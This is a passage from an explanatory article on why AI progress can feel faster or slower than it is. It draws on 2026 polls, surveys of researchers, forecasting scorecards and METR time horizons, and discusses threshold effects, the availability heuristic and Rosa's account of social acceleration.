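Records of people's work with AI are a cheaper alternative. In another study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. They apply only to tasks that staff chose to give to Claude, so the gain across all their work was probably smaller. The method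 also relies on a model's guess, rather than a person's, about how long the work would take without AI, and that guess also needs checking against timed work.

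## Why can progress feel faster or slower than it is?

People judge the pace of AI by what they expected, what they use it for and what they read in the news. Any of these can make progress feel faster or slower while the real pace stays the same. In 2026 most Americans said AI was developing too fast, and many forecasters found they had underestimated progress, but steady progress could have produced both results. The best-supported explanations are that forecasters have assumed growth rates that were too low, and that modest improvements have felt like leaps when they made a tool reliable enough to use.

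### Polls of the public

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the poll's other answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) report results from similar questions asked earlier that year.

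| Poll | Dates (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The "too fast" share is similar across polls partly by coincidence. In Pew's poll 16% weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. Among people who chose one, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll, 74% in YouGov's and 65% in AP-NORC's. Wording may also matter. YouGov got 71% with a similar question in early May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the "use" of AI was moving too quickly, which is a question about adoption.

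People who answer "too fast" are judging whether they like the pace, and people can dislike a steady pace or welcome an accelerating one. Researchers' preferences also seem to have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked some of them which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 38% chose a rate faster than the current one and 35% chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

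A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll came closer to measuring perceived speed. It asked 1,397 American adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, more slowly, or about as fast. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives the same 51% from a later YouGov poll.

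The answer "faster than I expected" is a weak measure of surprise, because few people write down what they expect. Someone who had never thought about AI before ChatGPT may well give that answer without having expected anything in particular. None of these polls included a question about whether AI is improving faster now than a year or two ago.

### What researchers say about their own field

In surveys, AI researchers name the area of AI they have worked in longest and say whether it progressed faster in the first or second half of their time there. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare three of these surveys. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first, compared with 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. They take this as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*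 (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, labels the second-half answer "accelerating".

Steady exponential growth can lead researchers to say that progress was faster in the second half of a period, so their answers don't show that the growth rate rose. If performance doubles every year for four years, from 1 to 16, it gains 3 in the first two years and 12 in the last two, so a researcher who thinks in absolute gains will say that the second half was faster.

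The largest majority also came in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so the second half of that time began around early 2021. If generative AI had obviously changed the pace, the majority should have been larger in 2023 than in 2016. However, the 2023 survey came before the break that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), reports that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that 250 people were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, and nobody measured whether their research had sped up.

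### Forecasts that moved both ways

Repeated forecasts may be a better record of surprise, because respondents commit to a date. In the researcher surveys, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

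But forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of people who had also answered the 2016 one. Their combined forecast for this milestone moved from 2062 to 2076, while the expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. These shifts are weak evidence that AI had slowed down in general but sped up at writing novels.

The way a question is asked can change forecasts more than a year of news does. In 2023, researchers who were asked to name the year in which the chance of full human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for the chance in particular years put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the revision in forecasts after ChatGPT.

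Accounts differ on how much AI progress surprised experts. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence concludes that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and finds it hard to reach any verdict except "just right". Both could be correct, since a group can be right on average about many dates and still be surprised by one system.

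### Why surprise isn't acceleration

A forecaster who assumes the wrong growth rate will be surprised again and again by perfectly steady growth. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months and she expects it to double every twelve. After t years, the true value exceeds her forecast by a factor of

2^(12t/7) / 2^t = 2^(5t/7)

Her forecast is off by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 2.7 after two and 4.4 after three. Because the error grows every year, progress may seem to her to be speeding up, even though the doubling time hasn't changed. If she instead starts from the latest figure each January but still assumes that doubling takes twelve months, her forecast will be off by a factor of 1.6 every year.

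Overconfidence has a similar effect. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest, and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Many gave ranges so narrow and conflicting that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. People who expect to be wrong 10% of the time but are wrong half the time will be surprised five times as often as they expect. Overconfidence alone would produce disappointments as well as pleasant surprises, so it can't explain why most of the recent errors were in the same direction.

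### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

People extrapolate exponential growth badly. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave an answer below a tenth of the correct one. The errors were larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

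Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same tendency in March 2020, when Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading more linearly than it was. In their experiments, unlike the earlier ones, warning people about the mistake improved their estimates.

These experiments did not involve AI, and professional AI forecasters have usually seen a logarithmic chart. The closest test is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) predicted the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours.

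| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 |

Starting from 1.5 hours, experts' median forecast fits exponential growth at METR's original doubling time of seven months, so the short-range error wasn't due to linear thinking. Forecasters seem to have used an out-of-date growth rate. METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 was already a little over four months, and at that rate the horizon would reach almost six hours by the end of the year.

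The longer forecasts are harder to defend. If the horizon kept adding hours at the rate experts expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach eight hours in 2028, but their median forecast was 2030. The same straight-line calculation for the public gives 2029, but their median forecast was 2037. Either these groups expected progress to slow sharply, or they didn't check that their two answers were consistent. The medians may also come from different people. Underestimation of exponential growth is a plausible cause, but the survey can't separate it from a deliberate forecast of a slowdown.

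METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The horizon had by then already passed three hours.

### Who was wrong about the last 18 months?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

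| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
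| Run rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most. But he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

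Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. *AI 2027* described an unusually fast scenario. It was too low on revenue but too fast overall, since progress on its measures has run at 70 to 90% of the pace it described.

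Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so that part of his surprise came from a real acceleration.

He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, since both are two points. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes this mistake will expect the slow early gains on a hard test to continue and will then be surprised when scores rise faster in the middle of the curve.

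Todd's scorecard probably exaggerates how many separate mistakes people made. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all use tasks with checkable answers, where the same training methods brought fast progress, so the three misses may reflect a single mistake. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, soon after a run of spectacular results in mathematics.

Another set of forecasts was much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on two tests of computer use and software engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So people who follow AI closely can forecast a year ahead quite well. The best evidence of general underestimation comes from 2026, when progress may really have sped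 up again.

### When a steady gain feels like a leap

A tool's usefulness can change abruptly even when its reliability improves at a steady pace. Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. With an AI agent, the programmer spends 30 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and if the agent fails she still has to do the job herself. If p is the agent's chance of success, her expected time in minutes is

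30 + 60 × (1 − p)

The agent saves her time only if its success rate, p, is above 50%. At 27% it adds 14 minutes to each job, so she gives up on it. Over the next year p rises in three equal steps on the logistic scale, to 50%, 73% and then 88%. When she tries the agent again, it saves her 23 minutes per job. The agent improved steadily, but she used it only at 27% and 88%, so the improvement seems sudden to her.

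Many programmers described a moment like this in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. There is reasonable evidence that a threshold was involved, since a threshold would turn a smooth rise in capability into a sudden rise in use. METR's time horizons had grown that year only slightly faster than their trend since 2023, but revenue from coding agents surged soon afterwards.

But METR also dates Anthropic's faster progress to about October 2025, so the programmers may have noticed a real change as well. Their accounts aren't enough to establish this, because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

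Mathematics has an even sharper threshold, because a proof that is 90% right doesn't solve the problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked AI models for failing at multiplication. By mid-2025, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

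The change shocked most mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after OpenAI published a large set of solutions on 6 October. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems.

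A threshold explains part of the mathematicians' shock, but scores on FrontierMath suggest that progress also sped up. The record was 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On the logistic scale, the gain in the first nine months of 2026 was about four times the gain in the whole of 2025. The exact ratio depends on the shape of the curve near the top, and this is only one benchmark.

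### When real gains go unnoticed

People can also miss progress when their questions were already easy for older models. If someone asks a chatbot ten questions a week and a new model raises its accuracy from 95% to 99%, wrong answers go from about one every two weeks to one every ten weeks. That change would take months to notice, especially if they don't check the answers. For someone whose tasks succeed half the time, the same improvement in log-odds would raise the success rate to 84%, which they would notice within days.

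The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 is the usual example of progress feeling slower than it is. Many ChatGPT users found the model disappointing, and some asked OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o. But GPT-5 was almost exactly on METR's trend, with a time horizon about 1.8 times that of o3, released less than four months earlier.

Easy questions are only one possible reason for the disappointment. Users also missed GPT-4o's friendlier manner, and Sam Altman said that a fault in the automatic switch between models had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. The horizon had grown more than fiftyfold since GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so regular users had already seen most of that gain. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of these causes, so the easy-questions explanation is plausible but unproven, though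 its arithmetic is sound.

Progress may feel slower than it is to people who judge AI by their everyday use, and polling loosely fits this explanation. In YouGov's survey of late May and early June 2026, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. Around the same time, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns the geometry of points in a plane. Few respondents would ever ask a chatbot about such a problem, and they may have been thinking of mistakes they had seen in ordinary use.

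People can also miss progress by raising the standard each time AI meets it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He complains that, now that this has happened, people claim nobody ever doubted it and name a new feat they are waiting for. He felt that events had "accelerated this summer and fall". His account is good evidence that informed people can watch the same results and disagree about the pace, but it doesn't show how common either reaction is.

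### Does more news make progress feel faster?

People tend to judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall examples, a habit psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. If developers release more models and news outlets cover each one, readers will have more examples to recall even if the yearly improvement hasn't changed.

News also arrives in batches, which can make progress feel faster. OpenAI published its mathematical results together, and Sauer wrote about what he took away from "this night". The same work might have felt more gradual if the company had published each solution when it was ready. A run of stories about accidents or lost jobs may add to the impression by making the technology seem to move faster than anyone can handle.

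For AI, all of this is plausible but unproven. A proper test would show similar people different amounts of coverage and ask them whether progress had sped up. The polls are weak evidence against a large effect. Pew found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September, after seven months of heavy AI news. However, the two polls are too different to rule out a change.

### Faster technology and a faster life

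Some people who say everything is speeding up may be talking about their own lives. In *Social Acceleration* (2013; German original 2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration that people often confuse. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means jobs, habits and knowledge go out of date sooner, so past experience becomes a worse guide to the future. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more actions and experiences into the same time, and often feel short of time as a result.

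Technical acceleration ought to give people more free time, and Rosa's explanation of why it often doesn't is simple arithmetic:

total time = number of tasks × time per task

If writing a message takes half as long as before but people write three times as many, they spend 50% more time on messages. The extra messages make life feel faster and busier, even if the technology improved only once.

Some evidence suggests that AI has this effect, but it comes mainly from one unusual company, Anthropic, whose employees already struggle to keep up with what their AI agents produce. Someone in that position could easily feel that AI is accelerating because they have more to read each month, whether the increase comes from better models or just more agents.

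Polls of the wider public show AI use rising without a clear change in daily life. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. But in March 2026, 21% thought AI affected their day-to-day lives "a lot" and 17% said not at all, and Quinnipiac describes these answers as largely unchanged over the year. Expectations about work changed much more, with the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rising from 56% to 70%. In Rosa's terms, people expected social change to speed up well before most of them had felt it in the pace of their own lives.
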